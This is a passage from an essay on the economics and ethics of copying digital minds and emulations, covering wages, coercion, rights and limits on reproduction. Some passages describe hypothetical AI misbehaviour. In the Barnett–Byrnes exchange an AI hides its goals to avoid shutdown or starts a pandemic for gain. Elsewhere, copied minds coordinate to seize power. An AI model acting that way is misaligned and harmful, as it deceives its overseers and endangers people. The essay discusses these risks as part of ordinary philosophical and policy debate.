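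Caplan thinks employers would use pain on emulations. In his 2016 rejoinder to Hanson on Econlib, he argues that modern employers avoid using pain only because workers would quit, which emulations could not do. His main example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked under threat of death and quickly built a bomb. He says Soviet and Nazi labour camps were unproductive because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

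Copying would also solve a problem that slave owners had. An owner who does not know what a slave can achieve will set some quotas too high and punish people to no purpose. Caplan explained in a later Econlib post that an owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death threats, see what they accomplish, and hold every other copy to that standard. He doubts that sympathy would restrain anyone, because he expects people to treat emulations much like video-game characters.

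Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. His review of slavery found that owners relied on pain and close control for rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. For complex jobs, they more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. He also notes in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brains they copied, so the first emulated people would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless somebody killed people in order to scan them.

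Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of Hanson's historical claims are wrong and others are open to dispute. For instance, Hanson says slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but in the 1860 census they were about a third of the population of the slave states. This figure matters less here than the contrast between kinds of work, which favors Hanson's argument because he expects most jobs for emulations to be complex.

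Neither side has evidence that fits the case. As Caplan says, most research on motivation concerns people who are free to leave. But the Soviet bomb is a single example, and fear may not have been its builders' main motive. Low wages also reduce the incentive to enslave minds, because a mind that earns $1,000 and costs $1,000 to run yields its owner nothing extra unless coercion makes it more productive. If pain raised output by 5%, owners who used it could undercut everyone else, and if it lowered output by 5%, competition would drive them out of business. Hanson accepts that full control is probably more efficient in some jobs. If the law allowed slavery, he says, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill all of them.

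### Work without play

Contented workers might still lead very narrow lives. In a scenario Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun" in 2004, evolution gradually removes most of what people live for. People enjoy jokes, love, games, art and friendship because the dispositions behind these pleasures helped human ancestors to survive and have children. Among minds that can buy copies of themselves, those with more money can have more descendants. If non-stop drudgery earns the most, minds that do nothing else will multiply fastest.

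No individual has to give anything up for this to happen. Suppose one lineage takes weekends off and grows by 1% a month, while another works every day and grows by 2%. If they start at the same size, after fifty years the first will be about 390 times its original size but less than 0.3% of the combined population. Bostrom distinguishes being outcompeted in this way from extinction, but he considers it a disaster too, because the hard-working lineage would use up resources that could have supported much better lives.

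The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted something similar in a review of *The Age of Em*, with employers drugging emulations until they could think only of the task in front of them. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that much apparent idleness is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help maintain relationships that matter at work. He does not promise that this would last in the long term. If he is right, Ruth's copies would keep as much play as makes them more productive, which could be a fair amount while they still have minds like hers.

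Bostrom also considers whether play might survive as a signal of ability. Many apparently useless behaviours persist because they are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and perhaps only a mind with ability to spare could be witty. He has three doubts about this. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and copying does not require one. Auditors might inspect a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders now read bank statements and ignore expensive watches. And a display that is hard to fake may have no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth. The doubt about auditing seems the most serious for emulations, because a client who wanted to know how good Ruth was could test a copy.

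In the 2017 essay "Ems evolve", the blogger at Bayesian Investor is more relaxed about this scenario because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work. He suspects that work feels unpleasant largely because careers demand planning over much longer periods than humans evolved to care about. He also expects that minds will eventually no longer need to work, once they have turned all the matter within reach into efficient computers. He sees two main ways this could go wrong. Even the tiny amount of resources needed to store a capacity for fun could matter over enough generations, and hostile neighbours might make constant defensive work necessary.

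His answer is good if enjoyment matters most. Anyone who values friendship or art for its own sake will think that a civilisation of happy clerks has lost a great deal. His answer also assumes that somebody has a reason to build enjoyment into these minds, which raises again the question of whether happy minds work better.

### Work without anyone to enjoy it

In Bostrom's other 2004 scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", emulations first make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. Ruth stops doing arithmetic because she can rent a better module for it. Later she rents modules for language and then for her personal decisions. A colleague who prefers to think for herself, as a hobbyist might knit her own cardigans, loses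 business to those who don't. Eventually the economy consists of modules and networks of modules, none of which need be conscious. It might be richer and more intricate than any earlier society, yet contain nobody who benefits from it.

The scenario assumes that human-sized bundles of abilities are inefficient. Bostrom admits that they might be the best arrangement, for instance if an arithmetic module and a language module work well only when fitted to each other. But he sees no strong reason to expect this, because the human mind evolved under the constraints of biological brains, and software has different constraints.

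The blogger finds this scenario harder to answer than the first. Giving up a millionth of what he values to double the rest looks like a good trade each time he is offered it, but a million such trades could leave almost nothing of him. He says it is some consolation that selfish minds would have little incentive to take the last step. But they would need to know which step was the last, and there might not be much left to save by then.

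### What could settle the question?

Much therefore depends on whether suffering, play and consciousness help or hinder productive work. Emulations would make the effects of suffering and play testable in a way they never were in humans. A firm could start a thousand identical copies of Ruth from one saved state, give some of them weekends off, frighten others, and compare the contracts they draft. In 1994, Hanson raised the possibility of rerunning experiments from identical starting points, with drugs or even torture, to change what emulations value. He did not advocate this but thought somebody would do it if it worked. The experiments could be cruel, and a firm that found cruelty profitable might not publish the result.

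Consciousness is harder to test. An unconscious program that behaved exactly like Ruth would draft the same contracts and insist just as firmly that it had feelings, so no one could tell the two apart by comparing their output. Results from emulations also might not carry over to artificial designs. Even if every human-like mind works best when happy and rested, a later design might need neither happiness nor rest.

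Given this uncertainty, Bostrom sees great value in arrangements that would let somebody step in if things went badly. He also suggests letting minds choose to end their lives if those lives become permanently worse than not existing. But that option would do little for the workers Bostrom and Shulman worry about most, because a mind selected for putting up with anything might never use it.

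## What is the case for leaving copying free?

The best argument for free copying is that it would make the world much richer, and a small part of the extra wealth could compensate everyone whose wages fell. Defenders of free copying also expect digital minds with ordinary rights to have little reason to rebel. Some add that competition among digital minds would revive a culture in decline, or that rising prices would hold down their numbers without a legal limit. These arguments make a good case for giving digital minds rights once they exist, but a weaker one for letting anyone make as many as they like.

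### Could the winners pay the losers?

Hanson accepts that copying would cut what most people can earn by working. He still expects total wealth to rise, counting land, houses and company shares as well as people's skills. Anyone who owned a bit of everything would be richer overall, because their other property would gain more value than their skills lost, and they could keep getting richer without working.

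In the worked example with ten billion workers, copying cuts the pay of the original million workers by $99,000 each, or $99 billion a year in all, and raises the resource owners' income by $9.9 trillion. The owners could fully compensate these workers with 1% of their gain, or about 9% if labour contributes less to output (*a* = 0.25).

If voters demanded help for the losers, Hanson would rather see politicians tax uploads and copies than forbid them. In the example, a tax of about $10 a year on each copy would raise the $99 billion. He notes that this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if one counts each copy separately. With free copying, however, the resource owners would bear the tax. Nobody would pay for a copy that could not cover both its upkeep and the tax, so the population would stop growing when the wage fell to $1,010, with nearly 200 million fewer workers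 than without the tax. Each copy would still keep $1,000, while the resource owners would lose about $100 billion a year. This assumes that the tax applies from the start. If a government imposed it on ten billion minds that already earned just enough to run, some would have to shut down.

Hanson admits that politicians might not manage any of this. Losers are hard to identify, and political systems have often failed to make deals that would have benefited everyone. Many people also have most of their wealth in a house and their own skills. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he suggested that the economy might double every month while retired humans lived off their capital. At that rate, $1,000 invested across the economy would grow to about $4 million in a year, but people with no capital would get no such return.

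Hanson also thinks that delaying uploading would increase inequality. Computers would keep getting cheaper while governments held uploading back, so once it began, investors could copy the first few people faster and run them at higher speeds. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. This is a reason not to postpone emulation, but hardly a reason to leave copying free, since a limit on copies per person would address the same inequality directly.

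### What copying could do for the copied

Minds that make copies might also be better off by their own standards. If copying is like parenthood, as Hanson suggests, a mind might prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, focuses more on what one person could learn from a few copies. A person could have a copy spend several years meditating, run at high speed to get the answer quickly, and take up meditation only if the copy was glad to have done it. Other copies could hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or sex, which would help the person check for their own prejudices. He also thinks that well-run virtual environments could protect copies from violence, hunger and disease.

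Karnofsky says the good outcomes depend on digital minds having basic rights. Whoever controls a virtual environment has almost unlimited power over the minds in it, and a dictator could program it to return to an earlier state whenever something threatened his rule. Most of the benefits he describes require only a handful of copies, and freedom from disease requires no copying at all. These benefits are a reason not to ban copying, but Ruth could enjoy nearly all of them if the law limited her to ten copies.

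### Would minds with rights keep the peace?

Many people fear that digital minds would multiply and then seize everything. Hanson responds by asking why short people don't join together to kill tall people. He says they could, but some of their best friends are tall, and they know that blond people might be attacked next. He thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wants emulations to live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people. He thinks it would be unwise to banish them to space, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property, and he says much the same about any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

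Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar case for AI systems whose goals differ from ours. An AI that its owner can modify or shut down at will has good reason to hide what it wants. Barnett gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to maximise paperclip production. If it can own property and make contracts, it can buy or manufacture paperclips openly. Theft would be a poor strategy, because the police could switch the AI off and it would then get no more paperclips.

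Steven Byrnes replied under the post that handing burglars the money would also stop them from sneaking around. He argues that whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for ways to get it. In his example, an AI expects to double its wealth if the humans it works with fall ill and die, so it starts a pandemic despite a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett pointed out that humans also want different things, yet they mostly cooperate. Byrnes thinks they do so largely because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and he sees no reason to expect this of powerful AIs.

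Byrnes's objection is weaker against emulations, since Ruth's copies would start out with her wish to fit in. But copying itself undermines the argument for peace, because although rights give a mind more to lose by rebelling, unlimited copying improves its chances of winning. A billion copies of an artificial mind with one shared goal could probably count on one another, as short people can't. Barnett's paperclip maker obeys the law because it is no more powerful than a person, but a billion of them together would be more powerful.

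In *Personhood for digital minds is good*, Harsimony (2026) expects larger numbers of digital minds to make the world safer. If digital minds owned themselves, more of them would exist outside the few companies that control powerful AI, and no single group could easily impose its will. This depends on who does the copying, because a million copies of one mind might concentrate the power that a million minds of different origins would spread. Harsimony would grant digital minds only market rights and legal liability for now, partly because nobody has worked out what to do about voters who copy themselves.

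Hughes, who debated emulation with Hanson in 2007, is more cautious. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), he calls for "a conservative immigration policy for machines". Democratic governments would decide whether and how machine minds with wills of their own come into being, and would expand the legal status of existing ones as they earned trust. He thinks even a cognitively enhanced elephant would be far more likely to fit into human society than a machine mind, because the range of possible machine minds is much wider than the range mammalian evolution has explored. Hanson's warning about segregated groups applies to existing minds with limited legal status, which would have a grievance, but not to limits on creating minds, since a mind that was never made cannot resent the decision.

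### Would competition repair a drifting culture?

Hanson has more recently argued that human culture needs the competition that digital minds would bring. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says that the world's cultures drift faster, face weaker selection and vary less than they did centuries ago. He is concerned with norms and status markers rather than songs or technology. One family can try a new song, but a norm works only if a whole community shares it, so bad norms die out mainly when other communities outcompete the ones that hold them. Hanson thinks this now happens too rarely, and that falling birth rates are one result. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an outside essay on his thesis, summarises his forecast that population will fall, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of high-fertility groups such as the Amish will take hundreds of years to build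 a new civilisation.

Hanson suggests that digital minds might restore the missing selection. If people could create them wherever it was profitable, and the minds were free to try new jobs and ways of life, their communities could grow and fail quickly, and workable norms could spread. He thinks strong limits on reproduction would leave culture adrift, and he does not trust governments to steer it.

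Even if he is right about the drift, selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is worth having. Bostrom observes that if a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not be a good outcome. He also warns against relying on evolution's past record. Even if life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any creatures able to consider that record would live on one of the others and look back on a long history of progress.

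Selection also does not require poverty, because communities can grow at one another's expense within a fixed total population if the rules let successful ones acquire more of the permitted places. A rule that gave every mind the same number of copies would allow less of this. Free copying might even worsen one of Hanson's problems, because an economy in which most workers descend from a few dozen people could have less cultural variety than the present one. The pause in innovation would come from a shortage of people, which a few hundred million digital researchers could make up long before anyone's wages fell to the cost of upkeep.

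### Do prices make a legal limit unnecessary?

In the discussion of Barnett's 2024 post, a reader worried that digital minds with rights would multiply until most of them were desperately poor. Barnett replied that humans face the same problem more slowly. A human population that grew by 1% a year would multiply by more than 10<sup>43</sup> in 10,000 years. He said a coordinated limit could work for both humans and AIs, but property rights offer another solution. When resources become scarce, their prices rise, which makes creating another mind less worthwhile.

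This is true, but prices stop growth only when wages have already fallen to subsistence, as they do in the worked example. Scarcity pricing is how a Malthusian population reaches its limit, and Barnett's own 2025 model ends the same way. Prices also would not restrain someone who wants minds for reasons other than profit. For example, a state that wants a million loyal supporters may pay their upkeep however little they earn.

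Barnett's argument is stronger for people who already own assets. He expects population growth to raise their standard of living even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks, and the resource owners in the example become a hundred times richer. The reader objected that the creator of a mind would not pay most of the long-term cost of the resources it uses. This is partly wrong, because with complete property rights somebody would have to buy those resources. But nobody pays for the effect on wages. Ruth's first copy adds $100,000 to output and lowers the other workers' combined pay by $50,000, which goes to the resource owners. Economists would call this a transfer rather than a waste, but a worker who owns nothing but her skills only loses from it.

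### What might markets fail to protect?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that friendship, art and play would survive without government intervention, even if people who value them spent their own money on preserving them. He is considering competition between "eudaemonic" minds, which keep such pleasures, and more efficient minds that have given them up.

He starts with property. Once the efficient minds are powerful enough, they might rob the others in a coup or a series of small attacks, or get governments to pass laws that favour the efficient. The others would steal some things from them too, but he expects the efficient minds to gain on balance. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what somebody already owns. Most of the universe has no owner, and the efficient minds would probably reach it first.

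*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about the subtler kind of robbery. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Companies that replaced people with AI would gain money to influence laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens. Retired humans living off their investments would then rely on courts and governments that no longer needed them. Hanson could answer that digital minds own property too and would fear the precedent set by robbing humans. This is some protection, though many governments have confiscated an unpopular minority's property while protecting everyone else's.

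Bostrom thinks the eudaemonic minds might survive even an open war over resources. The war would probably not set one kind of mind against the other, since alliances could include both, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an ally. Some eudaemonic minds could then end up on the winning side with permanent guarantees. He considers war a costly and risky way to reach a settlement that everyone could have agreed to beforehand.

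His second reason is that values may not last. Suppose the eudaemonic minds keep all their property, but each year one in a thousand of their lineages loses interest in everything except work, and none ever changes back. About 37% would remain after 1,000 years, and fewer than one in 20,000 after 10,000 years. To prevent this, the original minds would have to live on with the same preferences, pass them on undiluted, or gain as many converts as they lose. Copying could help. Bostrom suggests that before Ruth altered her own mind, she could appoint a copy of herself to watch the results, with the power to reverse any change the earlier Ruth would have rejected.

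The third reason applies even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. Suppose a million people each want the distant future to contain minds that enjoy life. If each gave $100, they would have $100 million. But each person knows that her own $100 will make almost no difference, so she spends it on something else, and the minds disappear although everybody would have preferred to save them. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it arises for any *public good*, meaning something that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. The problem would not stop Ruth from paying for her own holidays, but it affects whether such lives survive long after she and her friends are gone.

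None of the three reasons leads directly to a limit on numbers. Bostrom himself thinks a ban on the more efficient kinds of mind would be crude and costly. Like Hanson, he prefers taxes to bans. He would tax the practices that give those minds their advantage and subsidise the minds he wants to preserve, although he thinks some especially dangerous kinds might need an outright ban. He also doubts that a single country could keep such a policy going against less scrupulous rivals.

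### Is a limit on copying a form of slavery?

Hanson has said that strongly controlling digital minds, to keep them servile and stop their cultures from departing from ours, looks to him a lot like slavery. When a reader asked whether it would be slavery to let someone who wanted nothing more than to clean houses do it for almost no pay, Hanson said it would not. His main test was whether the minds were allowed to develop their own culture.

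A limit on numbers can pass that test. Suppose the law allows Ruth ten copies. She and the ten can still quit their jobs, keep what they earn and live by whatever values they like, so a world with this limit need not contain any slaves. If there were no limit but companies owned the copies they made, there could be billions of slaves.

The limit still restrains Ruth, who exists and may badly want an eleventh copy. Whether it violates her reproductive freedom is a separate question, but a government can restrict what people do without owning them. A country that allowed each couple only two children would be interfering in their lives without enslaving them.

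Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, asks why an AI with a suitably sophisticated mind should have less freedom than a human child, whom we allow to grow up and become powerful. The comparison is a good argument against controlling such an AI forever merely because it is not biological. But the child has already been born, so the comparison is of little help in deciding how many more minds anyone may create.

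Some proposals combine a limit on creation with a denial of rights. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes a declaration from the institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In it, the institute says that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them so that they deserve it. If nobody built such systems, denying personhood to AI would wrong no one. But if a company did build them, the denial would leave them without rights, and Hanson's charge would be fair.

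Opposition to servitude can also be a reason for limits. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that creating AIs with moral status who want to serve would impair their autonomy, which gives us some reason not to create them, though other considerations might outweigh it. Granting them rights afterwards would do little to help, because willing servants would use their freedom to keep serving.

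## Does reproductive freedom extend to copying and making minds?

Reproductive freedom gives Ruth a fair claim to make a few copies of herself, but it gives most artificial minds a weaker claim and companies hardly any. It gives none of them a claim to unlimited numbers. The usual reasons for leaving human parents alone concern pregnancy, family life, and the record of governments that have interfered with both, but a copy is made without a pregnancy and starts out as an adult.

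### Why do parents have this freedom?

Governments first recognised a right to choose family size in a global agreement in May 1968, according to UNFPA, the UN population agency. Under the United Nations' *Proclamation of Teheran* (1968), parents may "determine freely and responsibly the number and the spacing of their children". Some of the right's main promoters wanted fewer births. *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*, a historical essay, describes how John D. Rockefeller III got 30 heads of state to sign a statement in 1967 that called this choice a basic human right and warned that unplanned population growth threatened the world. They could endorse both ideas because couples with access to contraception tend to have fewer children. Free copying of digital minds would probably increase their numbers, and nobody in 1968 had to decide what the right would mean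 in that case.

Much of the case for reproductive freedom rests on bodily integrity. A government that wants to stop a woman from having a child usually has to do something to her body. *Therapeutic cloning and reproductive liberty* gives forced sterilisation and the denial of abortion as the standard examples of violated reproductive liberty. The case also rests on protecting family life, since officials cannot police decisions about children without prying into people's marriages and sex lives.

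The American legal scholar John Robertson (2008), in *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom*, argued that reproduction deserves protection because of what the experience of having and raising children means to people. He called the freedom to reproduce "procreative liberty" and treated it as a presumptive right, which a government may override only for a weighty reason.

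People also have good reason to distrust governments with this power. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people the state classed as mentally defective. Robertson notes that the court has never overruled that decision, although in 1942 it struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state sterilise habitual chicken thieves but not embezzlers. Many other countries have forced sterilisation, contraception or abortion on people to control population or "improve" it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012). Someone who sees nothing special about parenthood could still oppose letting governments choose who becomes a parent.

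According to a review of *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Onora O'Neill accepts that a liberty protecting people's private lives is important, but questions whether it should be classed with a much more ambitious idea of autonomy as free self-expression. The distinction matters for limits on reproduction because someone can oppose police intrusion into people's sex lives without thinking that people may have children as a form of self-expression. Having a child is also an odd form of self-expression, because someone else has to live the resulting life.

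Sarah Conly, another philosopher, defends limits more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that one child is enough to satisfy the interests behind the right to procreate, so a government may restrict further children if overpopulation would impose substantial burdens on others. Gheaus (2020), in *The ethics of parenting*, reports that some philosophers allow one or two children, on ecological grounds. Parents of three can reasonably object that their third child was not a repeat of the first, but the same objection is less reasonable from someone making her four-hundredth copy of a mind.

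### Ruth's copies

A government could stop Ruth from copying herself by refusing her a second machine, without altering her body or mind. The closest digital equivalent of sterilisation would be to edit her mind so that she no longer wanted copies. In Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), an imaginary company called OpenMind does something similar by giving an emulation named Emma a strong aversion to replicating herself. If bodily integrity has a digital counterpart, it protects Ruth from this kind of editing but not from a limit on how many machines her lineage may run on.

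Robertson's work on human cloning comes closest to her case. In *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited* (2000), he argued that if cloning became safe, the law should allow it for couples who lack healthy eggs or sperm, or who risk passing on a serious genetic disease, because it might be their only acceptable way to have a biologically related child. He left open whether fertile people could claim the same right, but in 2008 he wrote that cloning by fertile people falls outside any coherent idea of reproductive autonomy. He also thought society might want to limit the number of clones, though he expected that question to arise only if fertile people used cloning.

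Robertson's reasons fit Ruth's emulation badly, even though she has no eggs and so seems to count as infertile. He says that an infertile couple want a child related to them, not a duplicate of one partner. He answers fears that a clone would lack an identity of its own by pointing out that it would develop in a different womb and grow up in different circumstances. Ruth's copy has no childhood and starts with all of Ruth's memories. If raising children deserves protection, Ruth has a better claim to create a digital infant and bring it up than to copy herself. That claim would be limited, because a parent who raises her children herself cannot have very many.

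Copying could still matter to Ruth for serious and personal reasons. She might want someone to carry on her work, or the company of a person who remembers her parents. The copy's interests also count. Joyce Havstad argues that the commitment to personal liberty that supports a right to clone also obliges us to consider psychological harm to the clone. Ruth therefore has to consider how her copy would feel about remembering a wedding but having no husband.

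By Conly's reasoning, a copy or two would satisfy most of these wishes. Money is the motive most likely to apply as much to the thousandth copy as to the first, and the usual defences of reproductive freedom are not based on a parent's earnings. Admittedly, many human parents have wanted children to work on the farm, and governments did not forbid it. One good reason not to ask parents about their motives is that it would be intrusive. A numerical allowance would also spare Ruth such questions, because she could use it for any reason.

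Distrust of governments applies almost completely to her case, and there is more to fear because a copy starts with all of the original's opinions. An official who decides who may copy therefore also decides which opinions gain supporters, and refusing a dissident's application would be a form of censorship. This is a strong argument against letting officials choose among applicants, but a weak one against giving everybody the same allowance, which would leave officials little to decide.

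### An artificial mind that copies itself

Suppose an artificial mind wants only to restore coral reefs. It copies itself because there are many reefs, and it would be just as happy with a thousand good robots. If reproductive freedom protects the experience of parenthood, it doesn't cover this kind of copying, which is closer to hiring staff. People are free to hire staff too, but governments regulate hiring in many ways without violating anyone's reproductive freedom.

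Another artificial mind might care about its successors much as parents do. Its claim would then be about as good as Ruth's, and rejecting that claim because the mind had no human original would be arbitrary. The strength of the claim depends on what the mind values, which could be hard to check because a mind that wanted copies for other reasons would have an incentive to say it had parental feelings.

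An artificial mind might also want a copy as insurance against deletion. A stored backup would provide most of this insurance without adding a second running mind, so a limit on copies could still allow backups. If a government destroyed backups to enforce the limit, it would threaten the mind's survival, and the mind could object on that ground without appealing to reproductive freedom.

Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction has to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities to reproduce. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. On this view, an artificial mind could keep the right to reproduce but face a limit on how many copies or new minds it makes. The comparison shows that laws limiting how much someone may exercise a right are familiar, though it will not reassure people who think campaign finance laws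 violate free speech.

### A company that makes minds

In a story by Bradley and Saad, set in 2080, OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then trains and tests her until she is safe and useful enough to sell. Bradley and Saad list six differences between this and having a child. For example, OpenMind creates Emma to use her, whereas prospective parents may plan to love a child and promote its happiness for its own sake. OpenMind can also foresee that it will harm Emma, mostly for other people's benefit. Because she goes through many millennia of mental processing, these harms are far greater than those in a typical human life. OpenMind may also have to create and destroy many unsafe Emmas to get one safe one.

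These four differences are mainly reasons to think that OpenMind wrongs Emma. The other two differences concern the company's freedom. First, a company is not a welfare subject, meaning that it has no life that can go well or badly. Raising offspring is an important part of a good life for many humans, but it cannot be for OpenMind. Second, Bradley and Saad deny that liberal autonomy supports OpenMind's freedom to create Emma. The company admits that she poses a danger to humanity, and guarding against that danger would require restricting Emma's own freedom to procreate.

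The point about welfare is convincing. A company has no body for the state to invade and no family life to disrupt. Its owners and engineers have both, but they want a profit or a scientific breakthrough from Emma, and Robertson did not set out to protect those interests.

Fertility clinics are a possible counterexample, since many of them are companies too. Robertson argues that a ban on paying egg donors would violate the reproductive autonomy of infertile couples who need donated eggs. By the same reasoning, a ban on commercial copying services could violate Ruth's freedom if she had no other way to make a copy. But the freedom is Ruth's, so a company can rely on it only when copying her at her request, and only up to the number of copies she is entitled to have. It doesn't protect a company that makes a million minds for its own data centre, because that company isn't acting for a customer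 like Ruth.

Hobbyists are a harder case. Someone who creates a companion at home does have a life that can go better or worse, and he may love the companion. His claim resembles a parent's if he means to care for it and eventually let it leave, but not if he means to keep it, because no human parent has a right to keep a child permanently.

The point about autonomy is narrower because it depends on Emma being dangerous, so a company that made harmless minds could say it did not apply. The blog post *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* gives reasons for constraints that would apply even to harmless minds. One is that anyone who creates a being that matters for its own sake owes it support. Most parents provide this unprompted, but developers may do so only if the law makes them. Another is that, if digital minds are entitled to legal protection, a state can only protect so many of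 them, since protecting them may take many resources even if copying them takes few.

Distrust of governments slightly supports leaving companies free to create minds, because a state that licensed their creation could favour firms whose products praised the government. But states can make minds too, and anyone who fears state power has at least as much reason to want limits on a ministry that mass-produces loyal citizens.

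### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could reproduce about as easily as software, by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor that produces a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a reactor running day and night would produce about 105,000 children a year. They think societies would probably change the law to restrict how fast people could reproduce. Otherwise, they say, any welfare system would soon be bankrupt, assuming that at least some people would create enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. Lawmakers might require a deposit towards each child's needs, or issue permits. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with reactors, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

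They use this example to apply two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both principles concern beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Under the *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, they have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently, for instance if one grew from an embryo and the other began as a copy.

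The reactor shows that a limit on copying can respect both principles. The babies it produces are fully human, and lawmakers would restrict their creation only because it happens so quickly. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if a government applied them to humans as they are now. The example suggests that people can have this liberty partly because human reproduction is slow. It also removes pregnancy from reproduction, which makes a limit much less alarming because enforcing it would mean ordering someone to switch off a reactor rather than to have an abortion.

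Equal moral status does not require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman argue that when two patients need the same life-saving treatment, it may be right to choose the younger one because she will benefit more. They suggest that digital minds may likewise need different reproductive rules from otherwise equivalent biological minds, because digital minds are easy to copy.

A legislature could avoid separate rules by applying one ceiling to everybody. A limit of five new minds a year would almost never affect a human couple but could affect Ruth every year. The law could be unfair despite its neutral wording, since human lawmakers might choose five because it would not burden their own voters. A good test, drawn from the thought experiment, is whether they would keep the same ceiling if every voter had a reactor in the garden.

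The thought experiment does not settle which kind of limit to adopt or how strict it should be. The problem in the example is the cost of supporting children who cannot support themselves, but Ruth's copy can start work on her first day. A deposit to cover her upkeep if she lost her job might be enough to protect the welfare system. A fixed ceiling on numbers would need another justification, such as the effect of copying on wages. The reactor example is also better evidence of what societies would do than of what they ought to do. The two can differ, as they did when American states sterilised people against their will with the Supreme Court's approval.

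### What China's limit cost

China ran the largest test of a numerical limit on human reproduction. From about 1980 to 2015, it restricted most urban couples to one child, although many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl. In 1983, the harshest year, there were about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions according to official statistics, and many of them were forced. Because many families wanted a son, some aborted female fetuses or hid their daughters from officials. The 2010 census implied that about 118 boys were being born for every 100 girls, while the natural ratio is about 105. It also found some 13 million people without household registration, many of them children whose parents had broken the rules. Without registration, they had trouble going to school or getting medical care.

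The benefits are much less certain. The Chinese government credits its birth-control policies with preventing 400 million births, but demographers dispute this figure. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families. In the early 1990s it fell below the level needed to replace the population, yet the one-child policy continued for more than twenty years afterward.

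Robertson notes that American conservatives and liberals both reject forced contraception and abortion, even for overpopulated countries. Under US law, someone who was forced to undergo an abortion or sterilisation, or was persecuted for resisting a coercive population programme, can qualify as a refugee.

Limiting the number of digital minds would not require such surgery. Many Chinese couples broke the rules because of an unplanned pregnancy, but copying a mind would be deliberate, and authorities could refuse permission or hardware before the new mind existed. A digital population also need not age, so it would avoid China's problem of many retired parents relying on few children. The case for a limit might also be stronger than it was in China, because people there were already having fewer children, whereas selection would favour the digital minds keenest to copy themselves.

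A limit on digital minds could lead to selection much like the preference for sons. A company allowed only a thousand minds would have a strong reason to make the thousand most profitable ones, and might rarely make minds that were less obedient or wanted more time off. Enforcement would probably be intrusive too. Chinese officials tracked women's contraception and pregnancies, and officials enforcing a limit on copies might have to inspect privately owned computers, including those of people who had never wanted a copy. The long duration of the Chinese policy is also a reason to be wary of any limit meant to be permanent, since officials may keep enforcing it after the reason for it has gone.

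Unauthorised minds would pose the hardest problem. If Ruth may have ten copies and secretly makes an eleventh, the eleventh is a complete adult from the moment she starts running. Under the ontogeny principle, she has the same moral status as the other ten, so deleting her would be as serious as deleting one of them. A decent government would have to let her live and punish Ruth instead. If it refused to recognise her, she would be worse off than China's unregistered children, because whoever controlled her machine could switch her off and no official record would show that she had existed.

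## Do minds that could be created have a claim to exist?

A limit on copying does not wrong the minds it prevents, because they never exist. It could still make the world worse, if adding good lives makes the world better and the limit prevents billions of them. Whether adding good lives makes the world better is a central dispute in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well off they should be. Some views count strongly against preventing good lives, some favour preventing them, and others give no reason either way.

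### Who could complain?

Suppose the law allows Ruth ten copies, and an eleventh would have enjoyed her life. Ruth can complain about the limit, but the eleventh copy can't, because she never existed and has missed nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this idea by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Philosophers call views of this kind *person-affecting*. On the strictest of them, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody.

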